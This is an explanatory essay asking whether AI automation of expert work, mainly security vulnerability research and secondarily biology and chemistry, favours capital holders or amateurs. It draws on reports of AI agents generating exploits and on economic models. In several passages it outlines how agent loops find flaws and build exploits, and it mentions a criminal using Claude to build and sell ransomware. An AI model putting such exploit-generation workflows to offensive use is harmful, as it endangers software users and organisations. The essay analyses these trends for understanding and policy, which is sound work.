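# Does Automating Expert Work Centralize Capability or Spread It? Evidence from Security Research, Open-Source Software, Biology and Chemistry

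## What it means for an expert skill to centralize or spread

An expert skill centralizes when fewer people or organizations can use it, and it spreads when more can. Training has limited who can do most skilled work. A chemist or a security researcher spends years learning before anyone relies on their results. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do parts of that work, and the ability may pass to whoever can buy the most computing power or to people who never had the training.

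The change is easiest to see in computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and an exploit is a working method of using it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits from a private group of specialists, covering 2002 to 2016. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, had asked a model named Claude Mythos Preview to work overnight looking for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. They had a complete exploit by morning (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*).

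Anthropic's researchers used a simple method to find security flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a demonstration. A script repeated this many times, each time focusing the model on a different file, and a final run checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026) estimate in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that anyone could write such scripts in 15 minutes.

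The 22 days and the single night are not quite comparable. The specialists' exploits had to be reliable enough to hand to a client, while Anthropic, which sells its models, did not publish how often the overnight attempts failed. But the improvement between Anthropic's own models is hard to dismiss. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

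Automating an expert skill could most benefit the specialist who spent years learning it, the newcomer with a prompt, or the firm with the largest AI budget. One of Anthropic's searches for software flaws helps explain why people disagree about which. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The full $20,000 is far less than a specialist's yearly salary and a trivial expense for a large software company, but it is a lot of money for a student or volunteer.

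### Three measures that can move apart

"Better off" can mean three things. It can mean being able to do the work, with whatever help is available. It can mean earning from the work, through fees, wages, prizes or profit. It can also mean controlling the tools, with the power to refuse access to them, withdraw them or raise their price. People often argue about one of these using evidence about another.

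Access to a skill can spread while the income and authority that come with it centralize. Suppose ten appraisers in a country can tell a valuable old violin from a cheap one. Each does 100 appraisals a year at $500 and earns $50,000. A company then releases an app that does the job from photographs for $5, and 20,000 people use it in the first year. Many of them learn that they own a violin worth insuring. Insurers, however, accept only certificates signed by a recognized appraiser, and they recognize three of the ten. Those three now sign 500 certificates each at $400 and earn $200,000 apiece, while the other seven lose their trade.

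In this story, the ability to appraise has spread from ten people to thousands of amateurs (people without professional training in the field). Earnings have become more concentrated, going to three specialists instead of ten, with a smaller sum going to the app company. That company alone controls the tool and could close it at any time. If it let anyone download and keep the software, control would spread too, but the three appraisers would earn the same as before.

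Microsoft's payments to outside researchers are a milder, real example of this split. Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million to 344 people who found flaws in its products. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the company paid over $20 million to 562 people in the following year, which ended in June 2026. The total and the number of people paid both rose, but the average per person fell from $49,000 to about $35,000. AI is only part of the explanation, since Microsoft had also begun paying for flaws in third-party and open-source code. We can't tell from the average whether experienced hunters lost income or whether newcomers with one small find each pulled the figure down. The payouts also don't measure who controls the AI tools that many of these people now use.

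### The three fields

Vulnerability researchers look for places where a program's assumptions fail. They read code and trace data from where it enters a program to where it ends up. They also use fuzzing, feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. The flaws left in well-tested software tend to be subtle. In the old OpenBSD flaw, for instance, the code checked the end of a range of numbers but not its start. That was harmless until someone combined it with a second mistake and with numbers large enough to make the comparison give the wrong result. The combination let a stranger crash the machine remotely.

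Some of these researchers draw a salary from a software company or a security firm. Others sell exploits to governments, for whom a zero-day (a flaw with no fix yet) is worth the most. Independent experts often depend on bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional find (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but weeks of searching can also earn nothing. Kara Sprague, who has a stake in bounties because she runs the bounty platform HackerOne, expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings. She also told Zorz (2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*) that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026.

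Open-source maintainers receive many of these reports. Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and reuse, normally without paying, and maintainers are the people responsible for reviewing changes to it, fixing it and releasing it. When a report arrives, the maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it matters (triage), write a repair that breaks nothing else, and publish a new version. The reporter can make this much easier. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, the first of them after twenty minutes. The Firefox team told them that it trusted their reports because each came with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed repair (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

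Firefox is unusual in having paid staff. Most open-source maintainers work for nothing because the license gives the software away, so there are no sales to fund a wage. A bank may rely on a small library several layers down in its systems without anyone there knowing the library's name, and even a company that does know can wait for another user to pay for its upkeep. Some maintainers have employers who give them time for the work, and some live on grants or donations. Outside money occasionally arrives. For example, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

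Biology and chemistry differ from security research and open-source software because much of the work happens at a bench. A person can read every step for growing human cells in a dish and still lose them to bacteria through one careless movement with a pipette. Written procedures leave out much that experienced people do without thinking, such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy or how fast to add one liquid to another. Philosophers and sociologists of science call this tacit knowledge. After a reaction, chemists must also separate the product from everything else in the flask and confirm what it is, often with instruments that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The need for suppliers, permits and safety equipment further limits who can do the work.

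Feedback is also slower in biology than in security research. Anthropic mostly looked for memory errors, for which a standard checking tool shows immediately whether a crash is real, so a model can test thousands of guesses in a night. A biologist may wait days to learn that an experiment failed, and longer to learn why. AI that supplies all the knowledge in a field may therefore supply only part of the ability to work in it. Only experiments with novices can show how large that part is.

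### What people buy when they buy AI work

An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools and checking results over many steps. The flaw-hunting model described above, for example, opens files, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again. An agent costs more to run than a chatbot that answers one question because it reads and writes far more text.

AI companies measure that text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. At those rates, an agent that reads 400,000 tokens and writes 80,000 costs $20, half for reading and half for writing. An average run in the OpenBSD search can have cost about $20 at most. Money can buy more runs,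 longer runs or a more capable model, although the price of any given level of performance has been falling fast.

A low price doesn't help a buyer whom the seller refuses to serve. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or approved partners, so the developer can refuse or withdraw access. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. It said it was worried that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

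An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the numbers that training produced, are public. Once the files are out, nobody can take them back, so access no longer depends on the developer. But the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which most individuals would have to rent. A capital holder (a person, firm or state whose advantage is money, computing or equipment) can therefore still run more copies than a hobbyist can.

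### Threshold tasks and contests

Whether those extra copies matter depends on the kind of task. A threshold task is finished once the result is good enough, no matter how much others spend. Fixing a dripping tap is a threshold task, because the repair still holds if a neighbor hires a better plumber. In a contest, the reward depends on doing better than rivals or finishing sooner. Bidding for a house at auction is a contest, because whether an offer of $400,000 wins depends on the other bids.

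The same skill can serve either kind. A maintainer repairing a known flaw has a threshold task, more or less. A bounty hunter looking for flaws in the same program is in a contest, since bounty programs generally pay only the first person to report each one. How fierce that contest is depends on how often hunters find the same thing, and before AI agents they may not have done so very often. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a private stock of vulnerabilities within a year. (They were comparing one group's secret finds with public disclosures, which is not the same as comparing bounty hunters with each other.)

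Bug hunters who use agents may well find the same flaws more often than those who don't. Carlini and colleagues pointed each of their agents at a different file partly because the agents might otherwise have found the same flaw hundreds of times. If rival hunters all run the same model over the same code, many of them will probably find the same flaws, and speed and budget would then matter more. This is an inference from how one company set up its search, not a measurement.

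There are three main views of who will gain expert capability as AI automates expert work. One is that whoever can pay for the most computing and the best models will do the most expert work. Another is that capability will spread to amateurs, because AI supplies the training they lack at a price they can afford. The third is that when finding flaws or designing molecules becomes cheap, the next step of the work becomes the scarce one, and the advantage passes to whoever can check, repair, test or take responsibility for the results.

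## The case that automation gives expert capability to those with capital

Until now, someone with money who wanted expert work done has had to find an expert willing to do it. People who expect AI to favor capital think buyers will no longer need to. The security researcher Sean Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects this to happen soon in hacking. A state's or group's ability to write exploits and break into networks would then depend on how many tokens it can process over time, "and not the number of hackers they employ".

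### Exploit writing on a budget

Heelan built agents on two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and asked them to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Another of Heelan's agents had discovered the flaw, so there was no published exploit to copy. The agents faced six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals. In some they had to gain a command line on the machine, and in the hardest they had to write a file that the program had no normal way to write. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

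Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and most challenges took less than an hour. A full run on Opus 4.5 cost about $30. On the hardest task, the only one that needed more, GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens and took just over three hours, at a cost of about $50. Four agents were working in parallel, so Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150.

A hobbyist can afford $150, so these prices alone don't favor capital. Heelan's case is that as the tasks got harder, spending more tokens kept producing solutions, until "the limiting factor was my budget, not the models". If that continues, a buyer with a thousand times the money can attack a thousand times as many programs, or keep working on a difficult one after the hobbyist has to stop. A state that wanted a thousand times as many exploits used to need far more people who could write them. Six scenarios on one small program can't show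 how long extra spending keeps producing exploits, but they do show that a buyer can get exploits by paying for tokens instead of hiring people to write them.

Heelan says a task is ready for this kind of "industrialisation" if an agent can search for a solution without human help and a fast, accurate, automatic check can verify the answer. The search requires an environment to work in, suitable tools and a model capable enough to make progress as more is spent on running it. Exploits meet both conditions well. For example, QuickJS normally can't open a network connection, so an exploit meant to open one has worked if the connection arrives.

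In some tasks a wrong move ends the search, which may also block industrialization. An exploit writer can fail a thousand times on a private machine without anyone noticing, but an intruder inside a company's network may get only one chance, because a careless step can alert the defenders and ruin the operation. Using more tokens doesn't give the intruder another try. Heelan thinks the QuickJS results are less informative about this kind of work, which includes moving through a network and stealing data, but doesn't expect it to be impossible for agents. If companies let agents run their live systems, that would be one sign that agents can do such work, since an administrator who deletes the main database can't try again either. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated that job.

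Heelan also warns that QuickJS is a small target. It has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is simpler by at least the same factor. The agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not find a new general way to defeat any of them.

Later models have weakened the warning about size. The 181 Firefox exploits from Mythos Preview came three months after Heelan's post. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say what worried them most at Anthropic was that the model could also combine smaller steps into complete attacks. A security company's blog, Hacktron's *Security research & insights*, reports a test of three newer models or settings on Chrome. Only GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed an exploit chain, after processing about 2.1 billion tokens. That is roughly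 40 times what GPT-5.2 used on Heelan's hardest task, which is what someone who expects capital to win would predict for a bigger target. But at the dollar or so per million tokens that Heelan paid, it would come to only about $2,100. (Prices differ between models, so the real bill may have been quite different.)

### The end of scarce attention

Most software has been safe partly because nobody skilled enough to break it bothered to look. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years as a paid vulnerability researcher, calls this "a scarcity of elite attention" in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. The best exploit writers learned how font software arranges its memory because this helped them break into browsers, which were valuable and prestigious targets. They had little reason to study a regional bank's database or a hospital's printers. Criminals could hold such places to ransom, but a reliable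 Chrome exploit was worth more. Many of these neglected systems are also hard to repair, since someone may have to drive to the building and press a button.

Ptacek argues that agents remove this protection because a general model already contains much of what specialists spend years learning. It has been trained on large amounts of source code and every documented type of flaw, and it doesn't get bored. Attackers therefore won't need to choose their targets: "They'll just aim at everything." Ptacek had once imagined agents relying on elaborate security tools, but Nicholas Carlini's team at Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated, serious vulnerabilities with little more than a short prompt in a loop. Ptacek sees this as another case of "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's term for what he described as a pattern in AI research, in which methods built on human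 expertise kept losing to general methods that used more data and computing.

If the lesson holds in security, computing power becomes more valuable and the researcher's craft less so. This supports the case for capital but doesn't prove it, because Ptacek also writes that "now everybody has a universal jigsaw solver", which includes people with very little money. The essay gives good reasons to think specialist skill will stop being scarce, but the advantage will pass to the rich in particular only if aiming the solver at everything is also expensive.

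Ptacek tried the forecast out on veteran researchers, and none of them disagreed with its direction. One, at a large software vendor, thought layers of defense would keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find. This person expected the future to belong to people who can use program-analysis tools and formal methods, which prove things about software mathematically. Another, the smartest vulnerability researcher Ptacek knows, agreed that agents would find zero-days in everything, but saw those as variations on documented themes. Experts know many techniques that nobody has written down, and models may not rediscover them. (A friend in policy work disagreed about something else, Ptacek's fear that lawmakers will respond with bad restrictions on security research.)

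Ptacek answers that most exploit development isn't new science, and that the dullest findings of those 15 years tended to matter most. This is a good answer about how much work agents can take over, but a weaker one about income, because a government may pay most for the exploit that nobody else can make. A few people with undocumented techniques could earn more than ever while ordinary specialists lose their livelihoods.

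### How a skill becomes property

An employer can hire an expert but can't buy the expert's skill, so it has to pay again each time it needs that skill. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes how AI lets a company own a version of the skill instead. The company records its best customer-service staff, trains a model on the recordings and uses the model everywhere.

Automation can weaken workers' bargaining position and lower their pay even if they keep their jobs. Suppose an employee produces $100,000 of value a year, and the employer would get nothing if the job were unfilled. If they split the value evenly, the employee earns $50,000. Suppose a model trained on the employee's past work can then produce $60,000 of value by itself. The employee now adds only $40,000 and earns half of that, $20,000, while the employer's share rises from $50,000 to $80,000. In Cullen and colleagues'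 economic model, workers who expect this withhold what they know, which can leave the firm worse off too.

They also ran a survey experiment with 1,039 employed Americans. Everyone watched a video about what AI could do at work, but only one group learned that records of employees' work could be used to train AI. People in that group said they were less willing to document their work or accept more monitoring, though they may behave differently when a manager asks.

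Withholding their records may not help experts much anyway, because their knowledge overlaps. If nine of ten experts sell their records, the tenth has little left to bargain with. Cullen and colleagues find that letting each worker own and sell such data can leave workers worse off, even though their respondents liked that policy best. They find that collective ownership avoids this problem. Vulnerability researchers have already lost much of the chance to hold back, because they published their methods for decades and the models were trained on what they published.

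Even if a skill can change hands, one large owner won't necessarily make the best use of it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reconsider his argument for an AI that can do all human cognitive work. They imagine a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat, and tries harder when they expect to receive more of the benefit.

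A manager who owns the café could carry on alone if talks with headquarters broke down, so local ownership encourages the manager. Central ownership lets headquarters run the two cafés together, which can make everyone's effort worth more. Call the multiplier from running them together λ, and call the share of an effort's value that a manager could realize alone α. Leaving out what is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. The central arrangement gives the manager more reason to try when

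λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always puts in more effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is more productive whenever this condition holds. If a manager could realize a fifth of the value alone, running the cafés together must raise the value of effort by more than 60% to meet it.

The same model accounts for Hayek's objection. As long as only the local manager knows the neighborhood, headquarters gets nothing from a café without that manager, so local ownership is always better. The formula applies only after AI has made the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also limit how many cafés headquarters can coordinate. If it can coordinate only ten out of 100, the multiplier has to be ten times as large as it would be if headquarters could coordinate them all. AI raises that limit too.

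This argument assumes work whose parts depend on each other, which mostly isn't true of freelance bug hunting. A hunter can find a flaw and collect the bounty without any headquarters, so α is close to 1, and joint direction would have to roughly quadruple the value of the hunter's effort to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralization can still win when it isn't met, though the model gives much less reason to expect that. The model fits a drug company with several laboratories better.

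Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their historical evidence largely from retail chains. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, as firms such as Walmart used computers to move decisions from stores to head offices. This makes the mechanism plausible, but retail work is very different from finding new flaws in software, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

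Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that knowledge can also move from the center outward. A franchise's headquarters often knows things about marketing and supply chains that its restaurants don't. If a model can supply that knowledge, the owner of a single restaurant may no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the center to keep its advantage wherever coordination matters enough.

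### Buying talent without hiring it

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the boldest version of this case. It begins by explaining why talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. A rich person without talent in a field usually can't judge who has it. Talented people are rare, and the best often care more about their subject or their own project than about an investor's offer. This is why investors with huge funds still compete to back a few people in a startup.

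Copying removes these obstacles. Once one AI researcher has proved capable, anyone who can pay for the computing can run one copy or a thousand, on whatever work they choose. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. Drago and Laine conclude that whoever holds capital when this happens will have a permanent advantage, because nobody will be able to rise through talent alone. They expect AI companies to become "the new rentiers", collecting income from the rest of the economy as some states do from oil.

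Their premise is AI that does nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people can. They acknowledge that today's tools make small teams more effective and help people enter new fields. But they are describing a later stage, so a student who uses a cheap AI subscription to find a serious flaw isn't evidence against their argument. For the same reason, what has happened so far gives their conclusion little support.

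Even at that later stage, the advantage of having capital depends on the task. Drago and Laine expect the price of talent to fall massively. If an excellent AI chemist costs a few dollars a day, a billionaire can hire a million of them, while a schoolteacher can hire one. The extra 999,999 might be worth hiring in a contest to patent the best drug, but they probably aren't for a threshold task, such as working out why one batch of paint keeps cracking.

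### Whether competition gives the gain to users

If models now supply expert skill, the number of firms that can make good ones matters a great deal. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see strong reasons to expect few such firms. Training a leading model costs a lot, while running it costs relatively little. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. To recover that, a maker with one million customers would need $130 from each, while a maker with ten million would need only $13. Spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year, which reduces the number of makers that a market of a given size can support. The market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether it will grow faster than the spending.

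A company with better internal models can use them to build the next model faster, and this feedback loop may widen its lead. Model makers also depend on a chip industry that is even more concentrated. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips, according to one estimate from early 2024.

Yet the market Korinek and Vipra observed was fiercely competitive. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as the clear leader. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models could be expected to prefer the leader's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Pricing seemed close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost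 of producing one more unit.

Competition between model developers is the main reply to the claim that experts' income will pass to the owners of models. Suppose a specialist charges $20,000 to review a company's software, and an agent can do the same review with $200 of computing. If only one developer sold such an agent, it could charge $15,000 and keep most of what the specialist used to earn. Competition among five developers with equally good agents would push the price towards $200, and the company would keep the savings. Goldfarb likewise expects competing models, and open ones if regulators allow them, to limit how much power developers can gather.

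The reply works for ordinary tasks, which several models can do well enough, but it is weaker for the hardest ones. Only one model finished Hacktron's Chrome test, so a buyer who needed that result would have had one supplier. Becoming a supplier also takes capital. Elon Musk's company xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". If the model makers compete away their profits, the firms that sell them chips may still keep theirs.

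Cheaper models also don't make their users more equal. When the price of tokens halves, a hobbyist with $100 can buy twice as many, but so can a state with $100 million, and the state can still buy a million times as many as the hobbyist. The hobbyist may now be able to check a small program thoroughly, but has no better chance than before of finding the next flaw in Chrome before the state does.

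### What the case for capital requires

Automation gives expert capability to those with capital only if spending more on tokens keeps producing discoveries after the inexpensive ones are gone, and if the reward goes to whoever finds more or finds it first. If $150 is enough to find everything worth finding in a program, spending $150,000 on it gains nothing. A rich buyer without expertise must also do about as well as an expert using the same model. If an expert's direction doubles what the model finds, the buyer has to hire experts again. The need for an automatic check is less of an obstacle than it seems, because buyers can also pay for laboratory work in fields like biology, where the answer often has to come from a laboratory and tokens alone won't be enough.

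Experts' income will pass to the makers of models only if a few makers stay far enough ahead to charge well above their running costs. A fall in independent researchers' earnings or the closing of bug bounties wouldn't establish this, because software companies might be keeping the savings. Control will pass to the model makers as well only if a customer whom one of them turns away can't get a comparable model elsewhere, including by downloading one.

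## The case that automation gives expert capability to amateurs

People who expect automation to favor amateurs focus on who had no expertise before, while those who expect it to favor capital focus on who can buy the most once AI makes it cheap. A large software company could always hire a security researcher, so a cheap substitute only saves it money. A volunteer who maintains a small program could never afford one, so the substitute provides expertise the volunteer didn't have.

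### Professional work with less training

The labor economist David Autor argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI could let people with less training do work now reserved for professionals. Expertise pays well when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards, while a guard would need years of training to direct aircraft.

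Autor argues that computers widened such gaps by making information easy to obtain. This raised the value of deciding what to do with it, and doctors, lawyers and other highly educated people made those decisions. AI could narrow the gaps because it can help with the decisions themselves.

Autor's model case is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. The number of American nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. The nurses and doctors who created the occupation in the 1960s did so without AI. They had to set up training and certification, and get the rules changed despite opposition from the doctors' main lobby. AI could widen what nurse practitioners do, but a good tool isn't enough where the law decides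 who may do a job. Autor calls the thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

Autor expects AI to help people who already have a foundation of training, and doesn't expect it to let untrained people do high-stakes work in general. He imagines replacing the fuse box in a 19th-century house with the help of a YouTube video, only to find that the box is different from the one in the video. Someone who has never held electrical pliers would risk a shock or a fire, though an electrician might find the same video very useful.

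The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit partly fit this description because they were engineers, but they don't seem to have used much of their training that night. Unlike a video, which can't look at the viewer's fuse box, an agent can examine the program it is working on. Autor was writing in 2024, before agents could do this well, so the difference between some training and none may matter less now, at least in software.

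### Which part of the job disappears

Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) give a more exact account of what happens when machines take over part of a job. In *Expertise*, they model a job as a bundle of tasks, some expert and some simple. Workers must do every task that machines don't. They can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, so the hardest remaining task determines who can take the job.

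Suppose a town has 100 house inspectors, who each do ten four-hour inspections a week. An inspector spends two of the four hours measuring the house and typing a report, which anyone could do, and two working out which cracks are dangerous, which takes years to learn. The town buys 1,000 inspections a week at $150 each, so an inspector earns $1,500 a week, while people without special training earn $800. The town would buy 2,000 inspections a week at $90 or 6,000 at $40.

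Now suppose an app can assess the cracks from photographs. An inspection takes two hours, so one person can do 20 a week, and nobody needs the training. People who were earning $800 a week elsewhere start inspecting houses, and competition lowers the price until inspectors earn no more than that. The price settles at $40, with 300 people doing 6,000 inspections a week. The original inspectors each earn $700 a week less than before.

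If the app does the measuring and typing instead, an inspection also takes two hours, but only the original 100 people can do the rest. They do 2,000 a week at $90, and each earns $1,800. Both apps save the same amount of time, yet one cuts the inspectors' pay by almost half and the other raises it by a fifth. (The example ignores the price of the app. It also assumes, as Autor and Thompson do, that people buy a lot more when the price falls. If the town never wanted more than 1,000 inspections, the second app would leave half of the inspectors without work.)

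*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how automation changed the work of two kinds of clerk between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them the harder problems. Their pay rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost their expert tasks, such as tracking stock and working out prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their pay fell 13% and their numbers grew 175%. Across 303 American occupations, an increase of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required was associated with an 18% rise in pay.

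That figure depends on a rough measure of expertise. Autor and Thompson judged how expert a task was by how specialized the words in its official description were, and had to correct for words like "mop", which are rare in print but not technical. They also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could do more and employers needed only a limited amount of accounting.

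Early evidence from AI itself gives some support to the pattern. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the simpler tasks.

### Why experts can lose when a skill spreads

When the app judges the cracks, three times as many people can inspect houses and the town gets six times as many inspections. The original inspectors lose almost half their income because other people can now do their work. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation always increases total output but never makes everyone better off. A fall in experts' earnings therefore doesn't show that capability has gone to capital, because we would also expect their earnings to fall if capability had gone to amateurs.

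The newcomers in the example earn about what they earned before, and most of the benefit goes to the people who buy inspections. This is a problem for Autor's hope of rebuilding the middle class, and he acknowledges it when he writes that "if everyone is an expert, no one is an expert." Nurse practitioners probably earn well partly because the master's degree still keeps most people out. A tool that let anyone do their work would lower the pay that made the job worth entering.

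Automation may also raise experts' pay for years before lowering it. In the model, pay in an expert job rises as machines take over its simpler tasks, then drops suddenly when they take over the last task that requires expertise. HackerOne's payouts could have risen recently because security research is still in the period of rising pay, but payouts can also rise just because more people are finding flaws.

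The same task can be expert work for one person and routine for another. When AI writes basic code, a senior engineer gets more time for design, but a junior engineer loses most of the work an employer was paying for. Autor and Thompson expect this to lower starting pay in software, but they think it may also bring in more people who know what they want to build and lack deep technical skill.

### Assistants and independent agents

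In the cases so far, a machine takes over a task. An AI model can also answer questions while a person does the task, which changes who gains. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, find that AI that can only assist benefits the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that can work alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

In their model, a person's knowledge is a number z between 0 and 1, the share of problems that person can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and take the problems they can't solve to an expert. Answering a question takes the expert a fraction h of the time a job takes, so one expert can support

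n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If an answer takes half as long as a job and the workers can solve 60% of problems alone, an expert can support five of them.

Ide and Talamàs then add identical AI agents, more of them than people have time to work with. The table gives the resulting incomes for the people with the least and the most knowledge. These incomes follow from their equations and the settings they use in their illustrations, in which knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an answer takes half as long as a job. Someone who worked alone and solved every problem would earn 1.

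| | Income of someone who can solve nothing alone | Income of someone who can solve everything alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI only assists, solves 42.5% of problems | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| AI only assists, solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| AI can work alone, solves 42.5% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| AI can work alone, solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |

An AI that can only assist has no other use, so its help costs almost nothing. A complete beginner can use the better assistant on every job, finish 85% of them and keep all the earnings. The expert earns less than before because beginners no longer need to ask a person for help.

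When the agents can work alone, an agent's owner charges for the time it spends answering questions, because it could have been doing a job instead. The beginner has a question on every job, and each answer takes the agent half as long as a job would, so half of the beginner's 0.85 goes to the owner. Meanwhile, the expert can put about 13 of these agents on routine work and handle only the problems they can't solve.

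Weak agents that work alone are the worst kind for a beginner. They compete for the routine work but aren't good enough to be worth asking for help. They also draw away the best experts, who would rather supervise agents than people. In the example, the expert who helped the beginner before AI could solve 76% of problems, while the one who does so afterwards can solve only 53%.

Garicano, whose work on hierarchies the model extends, pointed to two findings that seem to conflict. AI assistants have helped the least experienced workers most, while companies have been hiring fewer beginners for jobs that AI can do (Garicano, 2025, *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*). Both findings make sense if the first is about AI that assists workers and the second is about AI that employers use instead of junior employees.

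Today's security agents are capable and work alone, so they are closest to the last row of the table. In that row, the people who know the least and the most gain, and the losers are in between. Someone who knows exactly as much as the agents always loses, because an agent can do everything that person can. In security, engineers with no security training would gain, as would the few researchers who can still solve problems that agents can't, but competent, ordinary bug hunters would be worse off. In a laboratory, where a person still has to do much of the work by hand, AI is closer to an assistant, which is better for beginners if they lack advice.

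The model assumes everyone can use the same AI at the same price, so it can't show what happens when a developer refuses to serve someone. It also assumes there is always more work to do. In an extension where agents are so plentiful that the work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. And if the AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people are worse off.

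### What employers ask of beginners

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) show in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* that where a company uses AI affects whom it hires. For example, junior lawyers at a firm might bring hard questions to a partner. If AI answers most of those questions in the partner's place, juniors can get help more easily, and the firm can hire juniors who know less. If AI does the juniors' drafting instead, the firm hires fewer juniors and wants them to know more, because someone has to notice when a plausible-looking contract is wrong.

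Automating expert work therefore lets less trained people do the job, while automating front-line work can exclude them. When expert work is automated, Xu and colleagues find that less skilled juniors initially send more problems to senior staff, so the firm may need as many senior people as before, or more, until the AI improves. Beginners gain access to the work in this model, but the firm still chooses them and decides which tools they use.

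### When the amateurs are criminals

Criminals don't need a license or an employer's approval. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), the security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warn that AI can turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities" and give average criminals an outsized advantage. They describe a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude to create and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They also describe Villager, a tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses a DeepSeek model to automate whole attacks.

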